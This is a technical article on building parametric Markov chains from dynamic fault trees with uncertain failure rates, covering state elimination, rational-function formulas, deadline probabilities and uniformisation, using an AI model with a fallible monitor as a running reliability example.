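# Parametric Markov chains for dynamic fault trees with uncertain failure rates

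## Dynamic fault trees, failure rates and two kinds of uncertainty

A fault tree is a diagram of how the failures of parts combine to make a whole system fail. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) traces the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to analyse a ballistic missile; the car, aerospace and nuclear industries rely on it today. A dynamic fault tree (DFT) adds gates whose outcome depends on the order in which parts fail, on spares, or on one failure setting off another. To compute quantities such as the probability that the system fails within a year, analysts usually turn the DFT into a Markov chain, a set of states with rates of moving between them.

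That computation needs a failure rate for every component. Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016), in *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, remark that in practice analysts rarely have all of these rates. The problem is worse for AI components, whose estimated failure rates are often uncertain by orders of magnitude.

### The gates

The leaves of the tree are basic events, each the failure of a single component. Gates combine them upwards to the top event, which is the failure of the system. An OR gate fails if at least one of its inputs fails, and an AND gate fails only if all of them do. In a small example from *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018), a PC fails if its memory fails, or if both the mains power and the battery backup fail. A tree with only these gates is static, which means that whether the system has failed depends only on which components have failed, not on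 the order in which they failed.

The order of failures matters when the PC needs a switch to change from mains to battery power. If the switch breaks before the mains power fails, the PC goes down even though the battery still works. If the power fails first, the switch connects the battery, and a later breakdown of the switch does no harm. A priority-AND gate models this dependence on order. It fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right, here the switch and then the power. If they fail in the wrong order, the gate becomes fail-safe, meaning it can never fail afterwards.

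A spare gate models a component that has a spare. The usual example is a motorbike with one spare wheel, which can replace either the front or the rear wheel, but not both. The spare is less likely to fail while idle than in use, and the dormancy factor, a number between 0 and 1, gives the fraction of the normal failure rate that applies while it is idle. A factor of 0 means the spare cannot fail before use, and a factor of 1 means it fails at its normal rate even while idle.

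A functional dependency makes several components fail together when a trigger fails. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, the trigger is a power supply that feeds two processors. Each processor can fail by itself, but losing the power supply makes both fail at once.

These gates are easy to understand individually but harder to understand in combination. Junges and colleagues show that when a single failure reaches two connected gates at once, published accounts differ on which gate reacts first, and that small differences in interpretation can change the computed reliability considerably. This ambiguity comes from simultaneous failures, so it doesn't affect a tree in which components fail independently and no event feeds two gates.

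### From a tree to a Markov chain

Markov analysis assumes that each working component fails at a constant rate, λ. The probability that it has failed by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), and its average life is 1/λ. A component with a rate of 0.1 per month has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing in the first month and lasts ten months on average. A constant rate also means that the chance of failure does not depend on the component's age, so after nine months without failing, its chance of failing in the next month is still 9.5 per cent. This is a strong assumption for anything that wears out or improves with use, but the tools still rely on it. *DFT Input formats*, part of the documentation for Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, lists several other lifetime distributions that Storm can read, but Storm's Markov analysis does not support the non-exponential ones.

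Under this assumption, a component's age is irrelevant, so a state needs to record only what has failed and, where a gate depends on it, in what order (for trees with spares, also which spare is in use). The result is a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC). A program builds it starting from the state in which everything works. For each component that can fail next, the program adds a transition at that component's failure rate, then checks from the bottom up which gates have now failed or become fail-safe. It repeats this from each new state, stopping wherever the top event has failed or can no longer fail.

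In such a chain, the average stay in a state is one divided by the sum of the rates out of it. The probability that a particular transition happens first is its rate divided by that sum. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which transitions with rates 3 and 5 leave the same state. The average stay is therefore 1/8 of a time unit, and the probability that the transition with rate 3 happens first is 3/8.

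The Markov chain grows quickly with the size of the fault tree. A textbook computer system with 12 basic events, a worked example on Storm's website, produces 1,426 states. Ghadhab and colleagues still analysed automated-driving trees of up to 300 elements in minutes, partly because the software merges states whose differences no longer matter.

### The two-rate example

Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an oil platform on which a pipe may burst while an emergency valve is stuck open. The burst pipe starts the accident, and the stuck valve only fails to prevent it. An AI model with a monitor has the same structure, and the smallest useful version has two rates. The model makes dangerous errors at rate a. The monitor, which should catch these errors, fails silently at rate m, so nobody repairs it. Harm occurs only if the monitor fails before the model makes a dangerous error. As a fault tree,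 this is one priority-AND gate with the monitor's failure as the left input and the model's error as the right.

The chain has four states:

| State | What has happened | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| All working | Nothing yet | To "monitor failed" at rate m; to "error caught" at rate a |
| Monitor failed | The monitor has failed silently; the model has not yet erred | To "harm" at rate a |
| Harm | The monitor failed, then the model erred | None |
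| Error caught, system safe | The model erred while the monitor worked | None |

Volk and colleagues give the same four-state chain for a bare priority-AND gate, with rates of 1 and 2 in place of m and a.

Time is measured in operating periods, so t = 1 is the end of the first period. A period can be a month or a thousand hours, as long as the rates use the same unit. For example, a monitor that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has m = 0.1 if a period is 1,000 hours. The figures below use a = 1 and m = 0.1, which are round numbers chosen for illustration and not taken from an actual product.

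The last state in the table assumes that a caught error ends the matter, for example because the operator withdraws the model at once. If the operator notes the error but lets the model keep running, the monitor will eventually fail and a later error will get through. Ghadhab and colleagues faced this choice when modelling hardware faults that a fallible safety mechanism covers. They rejected the priority-AND gate because, under it, a fault that the mechanism has covered once can never cause damage later. They instead used a sequence enforcer, which rules out the wrong order, but granted that a priority-AND gate might suit other purposes. In the two-rate example, a sequence enforcer would remove the transition to the safe state, and harm would become certain in the long run.

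### Three measures

The unreliability at time t is the probability that the system has failed by time t. It is the natural measure for a system with a fixed term of service. For the two-rate example, a formula in a, m and t gives an unreliability of about 2.6 per cent at t = 1.

The eventual failure probability is the probability that the system ever fails, with no deadline. For many systems it is one, because without repair every part eventually fails. Priority-AND gates are an exception. In the two-rate example, the outcome depends on which transition leaves the first state. With a = 1 and m = 0.1, the monitor fails first with probability 0.1/1.1, about 9 per cent, and the model's next error then causes harm. In the other 91 per cent of cases, the gate becomes fail-safe and harm never occurs.

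The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the expected time until the system fails. Storm's pages work it out for a motorbike whose two wheels each fail at rate 0.5 and whose spare fails at rate 1 in use, with a dormancy factor of 0.1. The program builds a chain of 10 states and reports an MTTF of 1.61, and the two rules above are enough to confirm this by hand:

1. At the start the rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to 1.1, so the first failure comes after 0.91 time units on average.
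2. With probability 1/1.1 it is a wheel that fails. The spare takes its place, the rates are now 1 and 0.5, and the bike lasts another 0.67 on average.
3. With probability 0.1/1.1 it is the spare that fails on its rack. Two wheels remain at 0.5 each, and the bike lasts another 1.0.
4. The average is 0.91 + 0.91 × 0.67 + 0.09 × 1.0, or 1.61.

The calculation works because the motorbike is bound to fail. Ghadhab and colleagues state that an expected time exists only if the chain reaches the failed state with probability one. The two-rate example does not meet this requirement because the time to harm is infinite in 91 per cent of cases, so the plain MTTF is of no use. Volk and colleagues suggest a conditional MTTF, which averages only over the cases in which the system fails. Here it is 1.91 periods, with an average of 0.91 until the monitor fails and one more until the model errs. Someone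 who sees this figure without knowing that it excludes the other 91 per cent of cases will think the system is far more dangerous than it is.

Replacing the priority-AND gate with the sequence enforcer changes all three measures. The unreliability at t = 1 rises from 2.6 to 3.6 per cent, and the eventual failure probability rises from 9 to 100 per cent. The plain MTTF, which does not exist with the priority-AND gate, is 11 periods.

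### Chance and ignorance

Every probability so far describes chance. Even an analyst who knows a and m exactly cannot say whether this monitor will fail in this period, and the 2.6 per cent expresses that uncertainty. Risk analysts call it aleatory uncertainty, and a fault tree handles it well.

Uncertainty about m, by contrast, is epistemic. The monitor has a fixed failure rate, but the analyst lacks the evidence to determine it. More testing reduces this uncertainty, but it cannot predict exactly when a monitor with a known rate will fail. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, makes the same distinction in its guidance: a probabilistic risk model already characterises the randomness of events, and the analyst has to treat uncertainty about the model separately.

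A single computed result leaves out the second kind of uncertainty. Suppose two analysts both enter m = 0.1. One bases this on the service records of several hundred monitors, and the other on a guess from a colleague who would have been no more surprised by 0.01 or 1. Both compute a 2.6 per cent probability of harm by t = 1. But if the true rate is 0.01, the probability is 0.26 per cent, and if it is 1, the probability is 20 per cent. The second analyst's information is consistent with any probability in this range, but the computed result doesn't show that.

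The difference between chance and ignorance is easier to see with many copies of the system. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies for one period, all with the same monitor and failing independently once the rates are fixed. If m really is 0.1, the company should expect about 26 cases of harm, give or take about five. Chance largely averages out over 1,000 copies, but ignorance of the rates does not, because a mistaken rate applies to every copy, so the company may see 3 cases, or 200.

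The analyst also can't ensure a cautious estimate by entering a high failure rate for everything. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a higher failure rate for the right-hand input of a priority-AND gate can make the gate more reliable. In the two-rate example, raising a from 1 to 10 makes the model err ten times as often, but the eventual probability of harm falls from 9 per cent to 1 because the first error is more likely to come while the monitor is still working. Such a model may not be worth having, since it would be withdrawn from service most of the time. The analyst therefore has to work out in which direction each rate pushes the result before choosing worst-case values.

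The NRC guidance divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, and unknown rates belong only to the first kind. In the two-rate example, uncertainty about the value of m is parameter uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether catching an error always prevents harm is model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty concerns routes to harm that the tree omits, such as an operator ignoring the monitor's alarm. Methods for uncertain rates address the parameters and take the tree as given, so they cannot reveal a wrong gate, which can distort the result as much as a wrong rate.

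Within that limit, an analyst who can't fix the values of a and m can still ask several questions about the chain. What formula gives the probability of harm for any values of the two rates? Which rate affects that probability more, and so should be tested next? Which combinations of rates keep the probability of harm by t = 1 below, say, one in a hundred? And if each rate could lie anywhere in a plausible range, with some values more likely than others, how widely would the probability of harm vary?

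## From symbolic rates to a formula

In the two-rate example, the eventual probability of harm is m/(a + m) for any positive values of the two rates. A program can derive such a formula from most fault trees, although it is rarely so short. The program builds the Markov chain with symbols in place of the unknown rates, then removes the states one at a time until only the formula remains.

### The chain with symbols in place of numbers

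Volk and colleagues report that symbolic rates leave the construction of the chain largely unaffected. The program uses the failed components and the gates' responses to determine each new state, regardless of the size of the failure rates. The rate only labels the new transition, so the label can be a symbol such as m instead of a number such as 0.1.

A rate of zero is the exception, because the program adds no transition for an idle spare whose dormancy factor is 0. If the dormancy factor is a symbol d, the program has to assume that d is positive. Likewise, Storm typically assumes that no choice of parameter values adds or removes a transition.

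A label can also combine several symbols. A spare with failure rate b in use and dormancy factor d fails at rate db while idle. If the failures of two identical components with rate λ lead to the same next state, the program merges the two transitions into one with rate 2λ. If a trigger fails at rate λ and makes another component fail with probability p, the chain has one transition at rate λp and another at rate λ(1 − p). All of these rates are polynomials (sums of products) in the parameters. A CTMC whose rates are polynomials in unknown parameters is a parametric CTMC. It represents a family of ordinary chains, one for each choice of parameter values.

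Some trees do not lead to a parametric CTMC. When one failure triggers several others at once, the model may not specify their order, and the chain then contains choices without probabilities. Volk and colleagues derive formulas only for trees in which no such choices remain after their simplifications. In their experience, this covers the vast majority of published trees.

Two of these simplifications account for most of the reduction in states. The first drops any element that can no longer affect the outcome. This gives the two-rate chain four states instead of five, because once the model has erred with the monitor working, the gate is fail-safe and the program does not add a state for the monitor's later failure. The second, symmetry reduction, treats identical parts as interchangeable, so "the left processor has failed" and "the right processor has failed" become one state.

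Whether symmetry reduction or dropping irrelevant elements helps more depends on the tree. Volk and colleagues timed MTTF calculations with numerical rates. One version of HECS, the textbook computer system, took 29.9 seconds without either simplification, 15.5 with symmetry reduction alone and 1.2 with only irrelevant elements dropped. On a railway-crossing tree, by contrast, symmetry reduction cut the time from 53.9 seconds to 0.1, while dropping irrelevant elements saved almost no time. With all simplifications enabled, the program solved all 38 railway-crossing trees in about a minute, while DFTCalc, the strongest competitor at the time, solved 29 of them in seven and a half hours.

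Using separate symbols for failure rates can undo part of this gain. Two processors are interchangeable only if they have the same failure rate, and a program can't treat λ₁ and λ₂ as equal. An analyst who gives every component its own symbol loses the symmetry, even if the true rates are the same.

### Eliminating states

The eventual failure probability depends on which transitions the chain takes, not on how long it stays in each state. The program can therefore replace each rate with the probability that its transition happens first. In the two-rate example, the chain moves from "all working" to "monitor failed" with probability m/(a + m) and to "error caught" with probability a/(a + m). From "monitor failed" it moves to "harm" with probability a/a = 1.

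State elimination then needs only two operations, which Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, describe as follows:

- **Bypassing a state.** For every state before it and every state after it, the program multiplies the two probabilities along the way and adds the product to the direct transition between them. It can then delete the bypassed state.
- **Removing a self-loop.** If a state leads back to itself with probability q, the program deletes this loop and divides the probabilities of all other ways out by 1 − q. The chain can't circle there forever, so only the relative sizes of the other probabilities matter.

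The program removes any self-loop from a state before bypassing it. When only the initial state and the end states are left, the formula is the sum of the probabilities of the transitions into failed states. In the two-rate example, the program bypasses only the state "monitor failed", which gives m/(a + m) × 1.

### A monitor that engineers repair

Chains of failures without repair contain no loops, because a failed component stays failed. Repair changes this. Suppose that engineers test the monitor at random times and fix it if they find it broken, so that a failed monitor returns to service at rate r. The chain then has one more transition, from "monitor failed" back to "all working", and the elimination goes like this:

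1. From "monitor failed", the chain now moves to "harm" with probability a/(a + r) and back to "all working" with probability r/(a + r).
2. Bypassing "monitor failed" creates a direct transition from "all working" to "harm" with probability ma/((a + m)(a + r)). It also creates a self-loop on "all working" with probability mr/((a + m)(a + r)).
3. To remove the self-loop, the program divides by one minus its probability. Over the common denominator (a + m)(a + r), the numerator of this difference is (a + m)(a + r) − mr. The two mr terms cancel, which leaves a² + am + ar, or a(a + m + r).
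4. The division is therefore ma/((a + m)(a + r)) by a(a + m + r)/((a + m)(a + r)). The factor (a + m)(a + r) cancels, then a cancels, and the result is m/(a + m + r).

With a = 1 and m = 0.1, the eventual probability of harm was 9 per cent without repair. If engineers restore a failed monitor after a tenth of a period on average, r is 10 and the probability falls to 0.9 per cent.

The two formulas differ most when the model rarely errs. Without repair, reducing a from 1 to 0.01 raises the eventual probability of harm from 9 to 91 per cent, because the monitor will almost certainly have failed long before the first error. With r = 10, the probability stays close to 1 per cent however small a becomes. When errors are very rare, the probability that the monitor is out of service when one occurs is m/(m + r), the long-run share of time that a monitor with these rates spends broken.

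Both formulas are wrong at a = 0. They give 1 and m/(m + r), but the correct answer is 0 because a model that never errs causes no harm. The error comes from cancelling a in the last step, which is allowed only if a is positive. The formulas therefore depend on the assumption that no transition disappears. They hold for every positive a, but an analyst who wants to include zero has to treat it separately.

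### From regular expressions to rational functions

The formulas so far are rational functions, meaning one polynomial divided by another. Daws published the first method for deriving them from parametric chains in 2004, and Lanotte and colleagues independently observed that the answers have this form. Daws used a technique from computer science that summarises all paths through a diagram in one expression. For the repaired monitor, let x be the step to "monitor failed", y the step back and z the step to "harm". Every path to harm is any number of round trips followed by x and z, which computer scientists write as (xy)\*xz. Replacing each step by its probability and the repetition by 1/(1 − xy) gives xz/(1 − xy), which simplifies to m/(a + m + r).

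The weakness of this method is that the intermediate expression can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states, according to the *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012). Hahn and colleagues' tool PARAM, described in 2011, avoids this expression by writing rational functions directly on the transitions and simplifying them after each step, as in the example above. The tool PROPhESY, which followed in 2015, computes the formula by elimination and supplies its derivatives. It can also divide the parameter space into values that meet a target and values that miss it. Volk and colleagues passed their parametric CTMCs to PROPhESY, and to their knowledge this was the first method for finding unknown failure rates in DFTs.

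### Expected times

To compute the MTTF, the program also stores the average stay in each state. When it bypasses a state, it multiplies that state's average stay by the probability of moving there from the preceding state, then adds the product to the preceding state's stay. When it removes a self-loop with probability q, it also divides the state's stay by 1 − q.

In a warm spare pair, for example, the primary component fails at rate a, and its spare fails at rate b in use and at rate db while idle. The pair fails when both components have failed.

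1. At the start, the total rate is a + db, so the average stay is 1/(a + db).
2. With probability a/(a + db), the primary fails first. The spare takes over and lasts 1/b on average.
3. With probability db/(a + db), the idle spare fails first. The primary carries on alone and lasts 1/a on average.

Adding these up gives

MTTF = (1 + a/b + db/a) / (a + db).

Two special cases confirm the formula. With d = 0, the spare can't fail before use, so the MTTF is the sum of the two mean lifetimes, 1/a + 1/b. With d = 1, both components age from the start, and the MTTF is 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b). If both components fail at a rate of 0.1 per month, the MTTF is 20 months in the first case and 15 in the second. An analyst who doesn't know the dormancy factor of such a pair will therefore misestimate its MTTF by at most a third, which may be too little to justify testing idle spares.

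The same steps give a formula for the motorbike from the previous section. If each wheel fails at rate w, the spare in use fails at rate s, and the dormancy factor is d, the MTTF is (1 + 2w/(s + w) + ds/(2w)) / (2w + ds). Setting w = 0.5, s = 1 and d = 0.1 gives 1.606, the value Storm computes from the numerical chain.

### Which measures have such a formula

| Measure | Rational function of the rates? | Example |
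|---|---|---|
| Eventual failure probability | Yes | m/(a + m) for the two-rate example |
| MTTF | Yes, if the system is certain to fail | 1/a + 1/b for a pair whose spare cannot fail while idle |
| Variance of the time to failure | Yes, under the same condition | 1/a² + 1/b² for the same pair |
| Conditional MTTF | Yes | 1/(a + m) + 1/a for the two-rate example |
| Unreliability at time t | No | 1 − e^(−λt) for a single component |

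Every measure marked "yes" is a solution of linear equations whose coefficients are rational functions of the rates, or a simple combination of such solutions. Solving linear equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which turn rational functions into other rational functions. To find the variance, an analyst can run the elimination again for the expected square of the failure time, then subtract the square of the MTTF.

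Unreliability at time t falls outside this group because it contains exponential terms, even for a single component. A deadline introduces these terms only when time is continuous. In a discrete-time chain, as Junges and colleagues note, the probability of failing within n steps is still a rational function because it results from n rounds of multiplication. In continuous time, the number of transitions before t has no fixed limit. Volk and colleagues therefore offer formulas and methods for finding rates for every measure they support except reliability at time t. They also cover the expected number of component failures before the system fails and two measures of how much each component contributes to the failure.

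The measures that are easiest to express as formulas are therefore not always the ones a safety case needs. In the two-rate example, the probability of eventual harm approaches one as the model's error rate approaches zero, yet a system using a model with a very low error rate may run for centuries before harm occurs.

### Why formulas grow

Most systems produce much longer formulas than these, mainly because each additional parameter multiplies the number of possible terms. A polynomial of degree 20 has at most 21 terms in one parameter, 1,771 in three and about 30 million in ten. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) shows that, in general, the time needed to compute the formula is exponential in the number of parameters but polynomial in the number of states and in the degree of the transition probabilities. An earlier paper by Lanotte and colleagues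 had claimed polynomial time for any number of parameters. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017) found the mistake in *Parametric Markov Chains* and showed that the claim holds for a single parameter.

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the growth with a row of states in which the chain survives step i with probability 1 − xᵢ. The chain has only two more states than parameters, and the probability of surviving every step is the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Expanding this product gives 2ⁿ terms, over a million for 20 parameters. The unexpanded product fits on one line, so part of the problem is how a program writes the formula.

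An example on Storm's website shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It models a protocol that sends a file in two pieces over unreliable channels and tries each piece up to five times. Storm returns a polynomial with ten terms, powers up to the tenth and coefficients as large as 250. If x is the probability that a message and its acknowledgement both arrive, this polynomial equals 1 − (1 − (1 − x)⁵)². The shorter form makes it easy to see that the transfer fails unless each piece succeeds in at least one of its five attempts.

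The long form is also less accurate when failures are rare. If each channel delivers 99.9 per cent of messages, the true failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding and subtracting terms in the hundreds causes rounding errors of roughly the same size as the answer. For very reliable systems, an analyst should evaluate a long formula in exact arithmetic or keep it in factored form.

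Fault trees add a difficulty of their own, since the number of states also grows with the number of components. Take an AND gate over components with different rates. For three components with rates a, b and c, the MTTF is

1/a + 1/b + 1/c − 1/(a + b) − 1/(a + c) − 1/(b + c) + 1/(a + b + c).

Every group of components contributes one fraction to the sum, so ten components produce 1,023 fractions. If all ten share the same rate λ, the sum simplifies to about 2.93/λ. Symmetry reduction also shrinks the chain from 1,024 states to 11, because only the number of failed components matters. The easiest way to keep a formula short is therefore to use one symbol for all components of the same type. This usually describes the uncertainty better too, since components from one production line tend to share an unknown rate.

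### Order and fractions

Programs can also limit the growth through the order in which they eliminate states and the way they store the rational functions, two choices that *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) stresses.

The order in which states are bypassed matters because bypassing a state can create a transition from each of its predecessors to each of its successors. A state with one predecessor and three successors leads to at most three new transitions, but one with 20 of each can lead to 400. Finding the best order is probably infeasible for large chains, because the corresponding problem for regular expressions is NP-hard and has no known efficient method. Programs therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as starting with states that have few incoming transitions. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) proposes storing each repeated part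 of a formula only once and referring to it wherever it occurs.

Fractions are a separate expense. To keep them short, a program has to find the common factors of numerator and denominator after each step, and with several unknowns this is slow. Hutschenreiter and colleagues avoid it by working with the linear equations directly, since eliminating states is much the same as solving these equations by Gaussian elimination. For the repaired monitor, let h be the probability of harm from "all working" and g the probability of harm from "monitor failed":

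(a + m)h = mg and (a + r)g = a + rh.

Multiplying the first equation by (a + r) and substituting the second gives a(a + m + r)h = am. No fraction appears until the last step, where cancelling the common factor a gives h = m/(a + m + r).

In larger systems, cross-multiplying like this would double the degree of the polynomials at each step, from 1 to 1,024 after ten steps. Hutschenreiter and colleagues use fraction-free elimination, which divides each new coefficient by a factor known to divide it exactly, so the degree after ten steps is at most 11.

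The benefit of the fraction-free method depends on the chain. On a small model with five states, all connected to each other, and 30 parameters, it took 2 seconds, while Storm's state elimination took 42 seconds. With six states and 42 parameters it took under four minutes, while Storm's solvers did not finish in half an hour. But on a model of an anonymity protocol with 2,928 states and two parameters, state elimination took 5.5 seconds and the fraction-free method took 21 minutes, partly because the new program stored every zero in the table of coefficients. Hutschenreiter and colleagues did not time any fault trees. State elimination is probably the better choice for most of them, because the HECS chain on Storm's website has fewer than three transitions per state and so resembles the anonymity protocol more than the small models.

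### What programs have managed so far

Volk and colleagues computed the formula for the standard HECS tree in 5 seconds. Its numerator has more than 400 terms, which makes it impractical to read, but a computer can evaluate it almost instantly for any values of the unknown rates. Their method handled the moderately sized trees in the literature, with up to 20 basic events and up to three unknown rates. They left larger trees as an open problem, explaining that the parameters appear throughout the chain. A component's rate labels a transition in every state where that component still works, so even one unknown rate can affect a large share of the transitions.

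Programs have since computed much larger formulas for other kinds of chains. Jansen and colleagues report that it took about 90 seconds to compute the formula for a model of an unreliable electronic circuit with some 300,000 states. That formula has 4,640 terms of degree up to 200. For a probabilistic network with 76 variables and 200 parameters, a program took about 400 seconds and produced roughly 7.5 million terms. Jansen and colleagues also cite experiments in which solving parts of the chain separately made the computation several orders of magnitude faster. The result for the network with 200 parameters shows that the exponential worst case doesn't always occur. It is less clear how far these gains carry over to fault trees, because neither example has failure rates that recur across the whole chain as a fault tree's do.

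Storm now splits the method between two programs. One, storm-pars, computes exact formulas for parametric models, and took 6 milliseconds on the protocol example above. According to Storm's list of programs, it reads general-purpose modelling languages, while storm-dft reads fault trees. All the examples in the storm-dft documentation use numerical rates, as do those in *Dynamic Fault Trees*, stormpy's guide to using Storm from Python. Neither mentions symbolic rates, so an analyst would need to test whether the current version accepts them before planning to use them.

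For a small tree, the analyst can get around this by writing out the chain by hand as a discrete-time model, with transition probabilities such as m/(a + m), and using storm-pars to derive a formula for the probability of reaching the failed state. To check the hand-written chain, the analyst can enter known rates into the formula and compare the answer with storm-dft's numerical result for the same tree.

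## Failure by a deadline

A safety target usually applies to a period of time. *Rate Reduction for State-labelled Markov Chains with Upper Time-bounded CSL Requirements* (Tati and Siegle, 2016) gives the example of a plant in which the probability of an alarm during the first 30 minutes should be at most 5 per cent. The matching measure is the unreliability at time t, the only one for which Volk and colleagues offer no symbolic method. An analyst can still derive a formula by hand for a small tree.

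### The formula for the two-rate example

Harm occurs by time t if the model makes its first error at some moment u before t and the monitor has already failed by then. The first error falls in a short interval du around u with probability a·e^(−au) du, and the monitor has failed by u with probability 1 − e^(−mu). Adding up the product over all moments from 0 to t gives

P(t) = 1 − e^(−at) − (a/(a + m))(1 − e^(−(a+m)t)).

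The term 1 − e^(−at) is the probability that the model errs by time t, whether or not the monitor still works. The subtracted term is the probability that the model errs by then while the monitor still works. With a = 1, m = 0.1 and t = 1, the difference is 0.632 − 0.606, or the 2.6 per cent quoted at the start. As t grows, the exponentials approach zero and the formula approaches the eventual probability, m/(a + m).

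When both rates are small compared with 1/t, the formula is close to

P(t) ≈ a·m·t²/2.

The model errs by time t with probability of about at, the monitor fails by then with probability of about mt, and the two events come in the harmful order half the time, so the probability of harm is about amt²/2. This approximation is too high by 4 per cent at a = 0.01 and by a factor of two at a = 1. The squared term matters when converting a target from one period to another. When the rates are small, the probability of harm in the first month is a 144th of the probability for the first year, rather than a twelfth.

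Very small rates also cause a numerical problem, because the full formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If a and m are both 10⁻⁸ and t = 1, the answer is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, smaller than the rounding error from computing 1 − e^(−at) directly. The short form avoids this problem, as do library functions that compute e^x − 1 accurately for small x.

### Why the ends of the range are not enough

The probability of harm by a deadline always rises with m, but not always with a. The table uses m = 0.1 and t = 1.

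| Model's error rate a | Harm by t = 1 | Harm eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.048% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.45% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The probability of harm is highest for a model with an intermediate error rate, because its first error tends to come late enough for the monitor to have failed, but still before the deadline. The probability is low for a model that rarely errs, which will probably get through the period without an error. It is also low for a model that errs constantly, because its first error comes early, while the monitor is still working and catches it.

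Suppose an analyst knows only that a lies between 0.01 and 10, and the target is a probability of harm below one in a hundred. The system meets this target at both ends of the range but misses it for every value of a between about 0.24 and 9.9. The highest probability of harm in the range is almost three times the higher of the probabilities at the two ends. If the analyst computes only the ends, as the "optimistic" and "pessimistic" cases, they will approve a system that misses its target over most of the range.

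In this example, P(t) is at most 0.30·m·t for any value of a, because 1 − e^(−mu) is never more than mu. P(t) comes close to this bound when mt is small and a is about 1.8/t. If the monitor fails at most once in 30 periods, the probability of harm in one period is below one in a hundred, however often the model errs, so an analyst doesn't need to estimate a. The bound holds only if a caught error takes the model out of service.

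### With repair, and beyond small trees

Repair leaves the hump in place. If engineers restore a failed monitor at rate r, the formula becomes

P(t) = (m/(m + r)) × [1 − e^(−at) − (a/(a + m + r))(1 − e^(−(a+m+r)t))].

When r = 0, the formula reduces to the one without repair, and as t grows, it approaches m/(a + m + r), the eventual probability found by state elimination. With m = 0.1, r = 10 and t = 1, the probability of harm is 0.54 per cent at a = 1, 0.71 per cent at a = 3 and 0.50 per cent at a = 10.

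Tati and Siegle state that there is no closed-form solution for the transient probabilities of a parametric chain, meaning the probabilities of its states at a given time. The formulas above are exceptions because their exponents can be written down. In a chain without repair, the exponents are the total rates out of the states, so an analyst can read them off the chain. With repair, they are the roots of a polynomial whose degree is the number of states the chain can leave. For the repaired monitor, that polynomial is a quadratic with simple roots, but there is no general formula for the roots from degree five upwards.

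Tati and Siegle therefore search numerically for a way to slow some transitions until a chain meets its deadline requirement. They multiply a group of rates by a common factor and repeatedly halve the interval of candidate factors to find the largest acceptable one. In their six-state example, the worst state had a 92 per cent probability of needing repair within five time units. Multiplying the rates of its direct transitions to repair by 0.089 brought that probability just under the limit of 20 per cent. Halving is quick, but it is only safe if the probability moves in one direction as the factor changes. An analyst who applied it to *a* in the two-rate example could settle on one side of the hump and never find the other.

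### Uniformisation

The standard numerical method for deadlines also works with symbols. The analyst chooses a number q at least as large as the total rate out of any state, and imagines a clock that ticks at random moments, q times per unit of time on average. At each tick, the chain takes a transition of rate λ with probability λ/q, and otherwise stays where it is. A chain driven by this clock has exactly the same probabilities at every moment as the original. The number of ticks by time t follows a Poisson distribution, so

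P(t) = Σ e^(−qt) · ((qt)^i / i!) · hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the probability of harm within i ticks.

In the two-rate example, harm takes at least two ticks, so the first nonzero terms are h₂ = am/q² and h₃ = (am/q²)(3 − (2a + m)/q). Every later hᵢ is also a polynomial in a and m. Because q is a fixed number, the exponentials are constants, so cutting the series off after a finite number of ticks leaves a polynomial.

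The error from cutting off the sum can be bounded in advance, because the missing terms can't be negative and can't add up to more than the probability of further ticks. With a = 1, m = 0.1, t = 1 and q = 1.1, stopping at four ticks gives 2.51 per cent, and the probability of more than four ticks is 0.54 per cent. The true value therefore lies between 2.51 and 3.06 per cent, and is 2.56 per cent. Stopping at nine ticks brings the error below one in a million.

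A symbolic computation needs a q large enough for the whole range of rates. If a can be as high as 10, q has to be 10.1, and the same accuracy takes 28 ticks. Han (2009) shows in *Diagnosis, Synthesis and Analysis of Probabilistic Models* that the degree of the resulting polynomial grows in proportion to qt. Her case study is a storage system that can recover from one error but fails if a second arrives before it has done so. The unknown is the probability r that the system checks for errors after an access. For a deadline of 150 time units and a queue of up to ten requests, the polynomial in r had a degree of up to 60 and coefficients between about −10⁷ and 10⁷. It gave negative probabilities for r below 0.08, even though Han used high-precision decimal arithmetic.

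Cutting off the series can't cause these errors, because each of its terms is a probability times a positive weight. They must come from rounding, as with the long polynomial for the file-transfer protocol. It is much safer to leave the series unexpanded, since each tick then only multiplies and adds nonnegative numbers. But this replaces the formula with a procedure that must be rerun for each choice of rates.

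### A random deadline

Another way to get a formula is to replace the fixed deadline t with a random one, made of k consecutive phases that are each exponentially distributed with rate k/t. Their total length has an Erlang distribution with mean t and standard deviation t/√k, so it is almost always close to t when k is large. The chain's states now also record how many phases have passed. The probability of failure by the deadline becomes the probability of eventually reaching a state where failure occurred before the last phase ended. This has no time limit, so state elimination can give it as a rational function.

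For the two-rate example, this amounts to replacing each exponential e^(−st) in the formula by (1 + st/k)^(−k). With a single phase, the result is short:

P₁ = a·m·t² / ((1 + at)(1 + (a + m)t)).

The next table shows how the approximation improves with more phases, again with m = 0.1 and t = 1.

| a | 1 phase | 10 phases | 100 phases | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.089% | 0.052% | 0.0485% | 0.0481% |
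| 1.8 | 2.22% | 2.79% | 2.89% | 2.90% |
| 10 | 0.82% | 0.98% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

Even with one phase, this crude formula reproduces the hump, so an analyst can use it to see that the worst case lies inside the range rather than at its ends.

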